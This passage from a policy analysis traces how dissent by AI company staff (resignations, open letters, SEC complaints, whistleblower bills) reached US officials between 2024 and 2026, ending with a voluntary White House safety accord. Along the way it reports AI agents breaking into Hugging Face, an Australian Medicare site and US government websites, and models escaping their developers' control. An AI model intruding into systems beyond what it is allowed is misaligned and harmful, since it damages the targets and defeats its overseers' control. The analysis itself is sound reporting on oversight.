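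An identifiable victim seems to matter less for a government's first step against a developer than for later lawsuits and legislation. The Garante did not need one to block DeepSeek. But a court will usually hear a claim for damages only from someone who has suffered a loss, and Garcia's testimony was far more persuasive in support of a new law than a statistic would have been.

### The objection that such action comes too late

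Action of this kind comes after somebody has been hurt, and no remedy is adequate for the families of people who died. It also tends to leave the cause of the harm in place. The Garante got OpenAI to add notices, forms and an age check, but ChatGPT could still make false statements about people. X restricted one way to get the images, but Grok kept producing them. The regulator did not decide in either case whether the company had tested its product properly before releasing it.

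Defenders of the approach can reply that it rests on evidence and that companies can challenge it. The Garante published its reasons, unlike the Commerce Department in its June 2026 order against Anthropic. Ofcom must show X its provisional findings and consider the company's reply before it decides. A regulator that acts on actual harm is also less likely to ban something harmless.

The reply is correct but incomplete, because a right of appeal may achieve little in practice, as the Italian case shows. OpenAI won in court three years after the leak, on a point unrelated to the evidence. The 2023 block harmed its business in Italy far more than the fine did, and it ended through negotiation, without a ruling on whether the Garante had been right to impose it. Ofcom's procedure is fairer to X, but nine months of it is a long time for people whose pictures are still circulating.

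Waiting for harm works best when each injury is limited and regulators can learn from early cases, so the argument for waiting doesn't refute the case for precaution against a catastrophe.

### What insiders contributed

Internal dissent doesn't seem to have triggered any of these interventions. The Garante cited press reports about ChatGPT's bug, and Ofcom responded to reports of images that anyone on X could see. Garcia and the Raines had each lost a child, and their evidence came largely from the children's conversations.

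The Meta document is the closest to an exception. Somebody must have let Reuters see the company's internal rules, and Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation of Meta the day after the story appeared. But the public doesn't know who the source was, or whether they had first objected to the rules inside the company.

Dissent within OpenAI played a part after the Raines sued. Their lawyer said he expected to show a jury that the company's safety staff had objected to the release of GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. The objections had not led any government to delay the release, but if he can show they were made, they would help establish what the company knew before the harm.

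## How dissent inside companies reaches governments

Internal dissent means objections by a developer's current or former staff, whether made inside the company, in public or to an authority. How these objections reach officials greatly affects what officials learn from them. For example, the Raines' lawyer says OpenAI's safety staff objected to the release of GPT-4o. If they did, no official could have acted on their objections while these stayed inside the company.

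### From a manager's office to a Senate hearing

Most dissent probably starts as an objection to a manager, and officials normally hear nothing about it. They may find out years later, if a court or a legislator obtains the company's records. Employees who object also risk their jobs. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and this uncertainty alone may keep other employees quiet.

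When an employee resigns in protest, officials learn that someone with inside knowledge was worried enough to give up a very well-paid job. They often don't learn much about what was wrong, because confidentiality agreements still bind people who leave. Leaving can also put employees' shares at risk, and AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, risked nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

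An open letter shows officials that people at several companies share a worry, and its signatories can stay anonymous. But they have to agree on a text, so it tends to be general, and a legislator who reads it may not learn which company to contact.

A complaint to an agency can be much more specific, because the person making it can attach documents and answer questions in confidence. But an agency can only enforce existing laws, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers don't involve breaking any law. An engineer who thinks her company's next model could help terrorists may have no agency to complain to, and no legal protection if she complains anyway.

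Testimony lets legislators ask follow-up questions in public. In September 2024 William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Officials can check a claim like that. But a witness needs an invitation from the committee, and most who accept have already left the company, so their knowledge soon goes out of date.

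### Four relations between dissent and intervention

Dissent inside a company can prompt officials to act. Government action can also provoke dissent. In February 2026, for example, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). A separate event, such as an accident, can cause both, or the government can invite dissent by asking insiders to come forward. Newspaper readers can easily confuse these cases because in each one a warning and a government measure appear within a few weeks of each other.

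When a government acts soon after an insider speaks out, the insider may not be the cause. On 1 May 2023, news broke that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI models, had left Google so that he could speak freely about their dangers. Three days later, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies at the White House. Officials probably didn't arrange that meeting in three days. More likely, the rapid progress of chatbots since ChatGPT's release had alarmed both Hinton and the White House.

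### OpenAI's departures and the complaint to the SEC

The clearest case of dissent that prompted officials to act began at OpenAI in May 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team working on how to control AI more capable than people, left within days of each other. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for 'right to warn'* reported that OpenAI set up a safety and security committee later that month that included many of its own directors.

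Journalists also revealed the agreements that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign, and the company soon backed down because of the press coverage, without an order from any official. Wiblin argues that staff objections, backed by public outrage, can work faster than legislation because AI companies fear losing the people they need. The reversal supports this argument, though OpenAI gave up very little compared with delaying a model.

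On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to stop threatening to take away the shares of people who speak out. They also wanted staff to be free to go to the public until the companies had a proper process for raising concerns. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

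Hilton and colleagues argued in a letter that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were "not yet regulated". The letter was addressed to companies, so government officials had no decision to make.

That changed in June, when anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements broke SEC rules against hindering people who want to report to the agency, which would mean that part of the problem was already illegal. A letter of 1 July to the SEC's chair called for swift and aggressive enforcement of those rules, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure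 agreements with employees*. The SEC responded to the complaint, but the Post could not establish whether it had opened an investigation.

The whistleblowers also gave the letter to the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the agreements might be stopping staff from making protected disclosures, which are reports of wrongdoing or danger that the law protects from retaliation. Grassley's office had the letter by 13 July, when the Post published its story, so he wrote to Altman between 19 and 31 days after his office received it.

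Five other senators, led by Democrat Brian Schatz, questioned OpenAI by letter in July. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* links the letter to the complaint and to a Post report of 12 July, in which employees warned that the company had rushed safety testing of its latest model, GPT-4o, which had by then been available for two months.

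The complaint clearly counts as a trigger for Grassley's letter, because he began by citing it and had a copy of what the whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair about it. Grassley told Altman that he had been warning about restrictive agreements for over a decade, so the complaint gave a new example to a senator who already had a remedy in mind, much as Kingdon would predict. But a senator's letter is one of the mildest interventions, and OpenAI could decline to answer it.

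On 15 May 2025, nine and a half months after that letter, Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, with Schatz among the co-sponsors. Staff had warned about dangerous AI, and the senators who took up their case mainly tried to protect their right to warn. This is understandable, because senators can see what is wrong with a non-disclosure agreement by reading it but lack the expertise and access to judge a safety test.

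### The staff letter on SB 1047

In California, legislators acted before AI company staff did. Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, three months before the departures from OpenAI. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to test for catastrophic risks, and protected whistleblowers. The legislature passed it at the end of August. On 9 September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, warning that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks. He vetoed it 20 days later.

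Companies including OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, as did several members of Congress from California, so the letter was one of many appeals to Governor Newsom. It was also poorly suited to persuading him, because he wanted empirical evidence and the signatories offered their professional opinion about the future. Some of them may have had better evidence but been unable to share it because of confidentiality agreements.

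Wiener revived SB 1047's whistleblower protections before the rest of the bill. When he introduced the contents of SB 53 in early 2025, they consisted mainly of those protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. He added the duties on safety frameworks and incident reports that July, and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto. Legislators evidently found it easier to agree that employees should be able to report a danger than on what companies should do about it. The staff letter may have contributed to this, but the protections were in SB 1047 before anyone signed the letter.

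### What whistleblower laws protect

Most American employees of AI companies have little protection if they report a danger that breaks no law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal law protects reports of a "substantial and specific" danger only when a government employee makes them. Protections for private employees generally cover only reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws also require a legal violation, though New York's does not.

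California's SB 53 and Senator Grassley's federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would each fill part of this gap. The table compares SB 53 with the text of the federal bill as introduced.

| | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
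| What they can report | A breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | A breach of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority to act | Regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, or people in the company with authority to act |

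Suppose an engineer at OpenAI had noticed in June 2026 that the company's test environment was insecure, and had warned the authorities before the agents attacked Hugging Face. California's act would protect her only if her job included managing such risks. She would also need reasonable cause to believe that the danger came from a catastrophic risk, which the act sets at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, or she could instead report a breach of the act, if she knew of one. Under the federal bill, she would only need to reasonably believe that OpenAI was failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public.

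The federal bill would also make retaliation easier to prove. Its burden of proof comes from a law for airline workers. An employee would have to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. No contract could take these rights away, and the company couldn't force her into private arbitration first.

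Neither measure covers employees who go straight to the press or the public, so neither would have protected staff for signing the Right to Warn letter. That limit is defensible because an agency can keep dangerous technical details secret better than a newspaper can. But this defense depends on officials acting on what they hear. If they don't, an employee must either stay silent or risk her career.

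Outside evaluators are missing from both lists too. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), OpenAI fired three safety researchers at the start of October 2026, one of whom had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. The three replied that they didn't believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond their job mandates. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and takes the researchers' side, and the public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. But if governments are to get most of their information about new models from evaluators, employees need to know what they can safely tell those evaluators.

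The bill was still pending in Congress on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill has sponsors from both parties, and Senator Grassley's office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in support of it. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but a different committee has jurisdiction over the bill. In June 2026 he and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September he tried to get the bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block.

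### The petition that executives signed

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the development of AI that automates AI research. A copy of the list made that day, in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), contains 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Two days later there were more than 1,200, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

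It is debatable whether the petition was dissent. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Anthropic endorsed the petition. OpenAI accepted in a statement that the world may at some point need to pace AI development (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). An employee who signs a petition that her chief executive has also signed isn't objecting to her managers. Still, almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, so some seem to have thought that signing was risky.

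The petition makes more sense as a request for government help. As Axios explains, no company thinks it can slow down alone, so even managers who share their staff's worries can do little. Officials learned from the petition that some industry leaders might accept limits that applied to every company. That is politically useful because legislators usually expect companies to fight such limits.

The timing suggests that the breach had some influence on both the petition and Congress, but less than it first appears. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists two bills on the safety of frontier models from the week before the petition, which therefore can't have prompted either. Senator Mark Warner introduced one on 21 July, the day of OpenAI's admission, so he must have written it earlier. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days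 later and cited the breach. The petition is about automated AI research rather than break-ins, so the breach probably drew attention and signatures to a concern that staff already had.

In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of AI companies about the models that had escaped their control, and added that the companies' top scientists agreed the incidents should be a wake-up call. Accidents and warnings from insiders can strengthen each other in this way, so it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

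### New York asks insiders to come forward

On 17 September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers to report "dangerous" or potentially unlawful conduct by AI developers to the state, according to *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity* (Gurrieri, 2026). Her office offered a secure portal for confidential complaints. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office had opened an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act, but James's invitation was wider because it covered dangerous conduct as well as unlawful conduct.

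Her power to act on what she hears is narrower. In the summary on Mondaq, her office named New York's data security law, the federal law against hacking, its general civil powers and the RAISE Act, which was not yet in force. A report of dangerous but legal conduct might therefore not lead to a case. Her staff could still learn from it which documents to demand later, or which gaps legislators should close. New York's general whistleblower law would also help people who work in the state, but whether it would help an engineer in San Francisco is less clear.

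The invitation seems to have been partly a response to dissent. Nine days earlier, Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. The next day, Governor Kathy Hochul said that "we have a responsibility to listen and act", as WPDH's *Warning That AI 'Could Kill Us All' Prompts Response From New York* reported. James gave cybersecurity, economic and broader safety risks as her reasons, so the July breach may also have been a factor.

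Two months after the alert, on 17 November, she announced a unit to enforce the state's AI safety laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Complaints through the portal are confidential, which makes people willing to report but prevents anyone outside her office from knowing whether the complaints contributed to her decision.

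The New York City Council is considering a proposal to give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law, Boston 25 News reported in October in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*. The SEC already pays rewards for tips about securities fraud, while Grassley's bill would only compensate people for retaliation. A reward could offset the loss of valuable shares, but someone who reports a danger that breaks no law would get nothing, since there would be no fine to share.

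### An illustrative calculation

How much an official should conclude from a resignation depends on how often people resign from companies that have nothing to hide. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose an official thinks that 5% of AI companies are hiding a serious safety failure, or 50 out of an imaginary 1,000. Suppose also that staff publicly resign over safety at half of those 50 companies and at a tenth of the other 950, where they may be mistaken or may object to something else. That makes 25 and 95 companies respectively, so 120 have had a public resignation, and 25 of them are hiding a failure. If the official knows only that a company has had such a resignation, the probability that it is hiding a failure rises from 5% to 25/120, or about 21%.

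Now suppose people in this industry resign in public more readily, so that 30% of the companies with nothing to hide have a public resignation. That makes 285 companies instead of 95, so a public resignation raises the probability that a company has something to hide to only 25/310, or about 8%.

The table also includes a case where non-disclosure agreements and the threat of losing shares work best at the companies with the most to hide. Only 15% of those companies have a public resignation, compared with 10% of the others.

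| | Hidden failure, after a resignation | Hidden failure, if nobody resigns |
|---|---|---|
| Resignations in 50% of failing companies and 10% of others | 21% | 3% |
| Resignations in 50% of failing companies and 30% of others | 8% | 4% |
| Resignations in 15% of failing companies and 10% of others | 7% | 5% |

When agreements stop the people who know most from speaking, officials learn almost nothing from whether someone resigns. Without whistleblower laws, officials also can't treat silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, which is a good argument for such laws even if one thinks most warnings about AI are wrong.

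A second resignation would raise the 21% to about 57%, but only if the second person decided independently. If two friends leave together after reading the same memo, the official learns little more than she would from one resignation. For the same reason, 1,134 signatures on a petition are much weaker evidence than 1,134 independent decisions would be.

A probability of 21% is a good reason to ask a company questions, and 8% may be as well, since asking is a small burden. Neither comes close to justifying a stop order by itself. Specific claims are much more useful. If an engineer says that hundreds of colleagues could copy a model's weights, an inspector can check, and how often engineers resign no longer matters much.

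### Are dissenters typical?

Because people choose whether to speak out, those who do may not be typical of their colleagues. Some took jobs in AI safety because they already feared the technology. They often know each other and read the same things. A few may hold a grudge or enjoy the attention. Critics of the July petition also suspected commercial motives, such as using regulation to shut out competitors or advertising how powerful the companies' products were.

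O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, says he signed the statement because he agreed with it, and that he believes everyone he knows who signed is sincere. He suspects that people look for hidden motives partly because the alternative is frightening. He is probably right about his acquaintances, and the anonymous signatories weren't seeking fame. Suspicion of executives is more reasonable, because their companies might profit from the rules. Even sincere people can be wrong, especially after years among others who share their fears.

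The calculation already allows for self-selection. If worried people are quick to resign whatever their company does, the resignation rate is high even at companies where nothing is wrong, so each resignation is weaker evidence of a problem. It is still evidence as long as people resign more often when something is wrong.

The employees who say nothing are also self-selected, since they have kept their jobs and their shares. An official who wants a more representative view would do better to question a random sample of staff in confidence than to rely on whoever volunteers. An attorney general with a subpoena could do this.

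## The resignations of September 2026 and the White House accord

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for four months, resigned and accused the company and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Three weeks later President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise to put AI models through several layers of safety checks. Few interventions have come so soon after such prominent internal dissent, so this is probably the best case for judging how much dissent can achieve.

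### One researcher's post

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. He wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Mint reported that he also said many executives and senior researchers spoke more mildly to the press but told him privately that they were afraid. When he left, he gave up his shares in a company that was about to go public, which made it harder to accuse him of acting for money.

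Several colleagues backed him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for keeping control of AI far more capable than people. He kept his job, but by 10 September two more safety researchers, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google, had announced their resignations. All four people who signed the 2024 Right to Warn letter while working at OpenAI had withheld their names, so staff had evidently become less afraid of speaking out.

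Coxon gave officials little they could check. When WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered "No, not yet", according to amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter. The newsletter defends David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks argued on a podcast that Coxon had disclosed no wrongdoing and that the episode looked like a planned launch. *The Wall Street Journal* published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon's post, and people from AI policy campaign groups were among the first to share it.

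Sacks has a point about the lack of wrongdoing, because a forecast is much weaker evidence than a document. The planning matters less, because people who resign in protest want attention and often arrange it. Birkland found that organised groups strongly influence whether a disaster changes policy, so it would be surprising if none had helped spread Coxon's warning.

Members of Congress reacted within a day. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, asked for a special session on AI. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that by 11 September dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* describes a broader reaction than earlier warnings from AI company staff had drawn, with comments from members who seldom join arguments about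 AI. Some were unconvinced, including the top Democrat on one committee, who told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

### The call to stop Anthropic's share sale

On 10 September Sacks called for government action against Anthropic, the company whose staff had raised the alarm. He wanted it investigated and said it should not sell shares to the public until the facts were clear, according to Perfil's *David Sacks exige investigar a Anthropic y frenar su salida a bolsa*. Sacks had left his post as the White House's AI czar in March, though the Argentine outlet still gave him that title. In September he chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The council offers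 advice and can't stop a share sale.

Sacks opposed AI regulation, but his request for regulators to step in fits his consistent argument that AI companies are responsible for their own products and should answer for any harm under product liability law. On 13 September he told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, but not to ask for an antitrust exemption or an approval process that would replace liability. The next day he said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, should explain how the company would make its models safe or "step aside", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*.

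An investigation did become public soon afterwards, though Sacks may have had little to do with it. On 30 September a senior official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was examining possible unfair or deceptive conduct by AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In mid-October the agency ordered both companies to hand over documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, as Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported. On 26 October, the day Anthropic pitched its share sale to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

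According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the FTC launched the probe during the summer. That was probably before Coxon or Sacks said anything. The questions also fit the summer's breaches better than they fit a resignation. Sacks may still have encouraged the agency to move faster or to announce the probe.

He did not stop the share sale. Anthropic filed publicly for it on 26 October, 46 days after he spoke (PBS News, *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). On 2 November the company still planned to sell the shares that month. That day Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, asked the financial markets regulator to intervene for a different reason, the size of the company's spending commitments.

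### The executives ask for a slower pace

On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay. He argued that companies had to slow the rate at which they make models more capable, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and might advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. He also warned against a slowdown that relied on trusting China. He thought China might come to dominate the world if the United States held back and China secretly didn't.

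Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed within hours. Altman added that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks". So the executives were probably discussing a slowdown before Coxon resigned, and he affected when they talked about it in public.

The companies had a practical reason to involve the government. Competitors that agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law, and executives worried about this, according to a *New York Times* report in *The Irish Times*. OpenAI had said on 9 September that it wanted mandatory national safety requirements.

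Republican leaders were much less keen. On 13 September House Speaker Mike Johnson said on television that Congress couldn't "rush into" rules, because it had to avoid losing ground to China. He planned to bring all the companies together in "one big meeting" instead. Trump told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were raising things that wouldn't happen, and he called the warnings a hoax that month.

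Coxon, who appeared on the same television programme as Johnson, said Congress should insist that the leading developers regulate themselves for now, while it worked out a longer-term way to slow AI down. He believed that the developers' leaders sincerely wanted to slow down, and that a law requiring a "kill switch" would soon be out of date. Nobody has shown that the White House took his advice, but the accord it signed 16 days later was closer to the temporary self-regulation he proposed than to the binding rules that many of his supporters in Congress wanted.

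### What the companies signed

Trump signed the accord after a lunch at the White House on 29 September. The text fits on one page. As quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, it commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. It pays particular attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that models do not break into other systems.
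2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company makes the same check.
4. **A committee of the board.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that problems get fixed.

The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for his company. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists others who came to the meeting but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Microsoft's missing signature is notable because the company had agreed in May to let the government test its models before release.

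The first layer's one real strength is that it applies during training. Many legal triggers in China, Europe and the American states depend on a company releasing a model. The main model in the July breach of Hugging Face was internal, so a promise to monitor models before release addresses that kind of accident.

The accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or settle on one way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can therefore choose its own examiner and largely decide what the examiner looks at. None of the four layers obliges a company to tell the government about an accident, publish an audit or hold back a dangerous model. The accord also omits the slower pace that Amodei had asked for. No court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

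The accord also gives the government less oversight than the June executive order, whose voluntary framework lets officials examine models before release. Under the accord, the companies report to their own boards.

The accord had no deadlines until officials met the six companies again on 3 December, 65 days after the signing. According to CNA, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the outside auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They also committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The White House said only that the companies "will aim" for their board committees to meet by then to review compliance.

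These dates make the promise easier to check. In January a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company with no answer will look bad. But a company could meet both deadlines with a weak auditor and low standards.

### Words, inquiries and laws

Much of what happened in the weeks after Coxon resigned consisted of statements. The table shows the first federal response of each kind after his post.

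| Kind of response | First example | Days after the post |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Members of Congress call for new rules, 9 September | 1 |
| Investigation | Senator Hawley writes to OpenAI, 9 September | 1 |
| Voluntary commitment | White House accord, 29 September | 21 |
| Binding law on frontier AI | None by early December | – |

Congress had little time to pass a law before the election. On 11 September the House had only four working days left before the election, followed by a six-week recess. Solender mentions one related bill that Johnson planned to bring to the House floor in that time, a narrow one on data centers. No bill on frontier model safety appears to have reached the floor by the time of the accord, or by early December. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that several bills and drafts were circulating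 in the Capitol on 4 December, but members had no clear agreement on which ideas to put in a final law.

The states did more. On 9 September, California's governor signed a law setting rules for the independent auditors who evaluate AI products. Coxon can't have prompted that law, since the legislature had to pass it before the governor signed it. In mid-October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws.

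### Did the resignation trigger the accord?

Coxon's resignation easily passes the test of timing. It was public knowledge 21 days before the signing, and members of Congress and the president had commented on the warnings it prompted.

The claim is much weaker on whether officials cited the event. Members of Congress named Coxon when they called for new rules, so he plausibly prompted their statements. There is no comparable evidence for the accord. Trump dismissed the warnings, and the accord text quoted in the press doesn't mention extinction, resignations or employees. Trump may have been unwilling to give his critics credit, but that is a guess.

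No draft of the accord from before 8 September has become public. Johnson announced his plan for a meeting with the companies five days after Coxon's post, while answering questions about the alarm that followed it, which suggests the alarm helped bring about some kind of meeting. But the idea of requiring audits was older than the post. Six House members from both parties had proposed independent security audits in July, Illinois had just made yearly audits compulsory, and California's law on auditors was waiting for a signature. The resignation might explain why the companies and the president met in September, but it can't explain why they agreed on audits.

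Neither the Right to Warn letter of 2024 nor the "Pacing the Frontier" petition of July 2026 led to an accord. Coxon reached far more people, with 123 million views in 24 hours according to the newsletter that defends Sacks, and the idea that AI might kill everyone is easier to grasp than the petition's request for tools to pace research. But by September companies had disclosed more accidents and the election was closer, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

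### The July breaches as a rival cause

The breaches more likely explain what the accord contains. Its first layer requires companies to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ...", which fairly describes what went wrong at Hugging Face. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects this wording to accidents that three of the six signatories had disclosed. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission.

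But OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, 70 days before the signing, and the White House at first only monitored the situation. The breach alone therefore cannot explain why the White House acted at the end of September.

More accidents may partly explain the accord. *The New York Times* reported on 23 September that OpenAI's agents had attacked an Australian Medicare site, and two days later that they had attacked websites of US government agencies, according to links in the article by Koch and two other whistleblower advocates. A president has an obvious reason to respond when an American company's product attacks his government's websites. These reports came within a week of the accord, so they fit its date better than Coxon's post does. No official has said publicly that they influenced the accord, and the White House may have invited the executives before the reports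 appeared.

The breaches and the resignation are also linked causes. The Irish Times reported that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind started meeting after the Hugging Face disclosure to discuss what to do. Coxon said that incidents of this kind had made him more worried, though he described his decision as "mostly a gradual emotional thing". Without the breaches, he might have stayed at Anthropic longer, and his warning might have seemed less believable.

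### What the companies wanted

Companies seldom ask for rules, so the requests from OpenAI and Anthropic may have changed what the White House thought it could get. The requests also help to explain why six competitors were willing to sign the accord. In it, the companies also agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards together. That is useful to companies worried about antitrust law, but meeting about standards is very different from agreeing to slow down, and the accord can't suspend antitrust law.

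The companies' requests do little to explain the form of the accord. OpenAI had asked for mandatory requirements, but the accord made them voluntary, and it did not include the slower pace Amodei had asked for. The White House apparently accepted the part of the companies' case that required the least of it, their offer to check their own models more carefully.

By October, Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill, which suggests that it wanted some law. But the public evidence can't rule out the sceptical view that the companies never wanted more than the accord and asked for strict rules because they knew Trump would refuse.

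### The election

The accord came 35 days before the congressional elections of 3 November. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The party that controlled both the White House and Congress had good reason to show it was doing something, and a voluntary accord was about the only thing it could finish in time.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. No named official seems to have linked the accord to the election. The election date had been known for years, so it can't by itself explain why the White House waited until late September. More likely, the election made it politically riskier to ignore the alarm that Coxon and the accidents had caused. In Kingdon's terms, the accidents supplied the problem, the audit proposals supplied the policy, and the election made the politics more favorable to action.

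If the accord was meant to take the issue away from the Democrats, it didn't work very well. They won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll seems to combine two subjects, though, and someone angry about a data center's effect on electricity bills may not care about runaway AI.

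Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker in January, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. In November, House members from both parties launched an AI safety caucus, which plans to look into accidents as they happen and advise Congress on how to respond.

The evidence suggests that Coxon's resignation made the accord come sooner but had little influence on its terms. If he had stayed at Anthropic, the breaches and the companies' requests would probably have led to some voluntary agreement anyway, perhaps after the election.

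### OpenAI's dismissals

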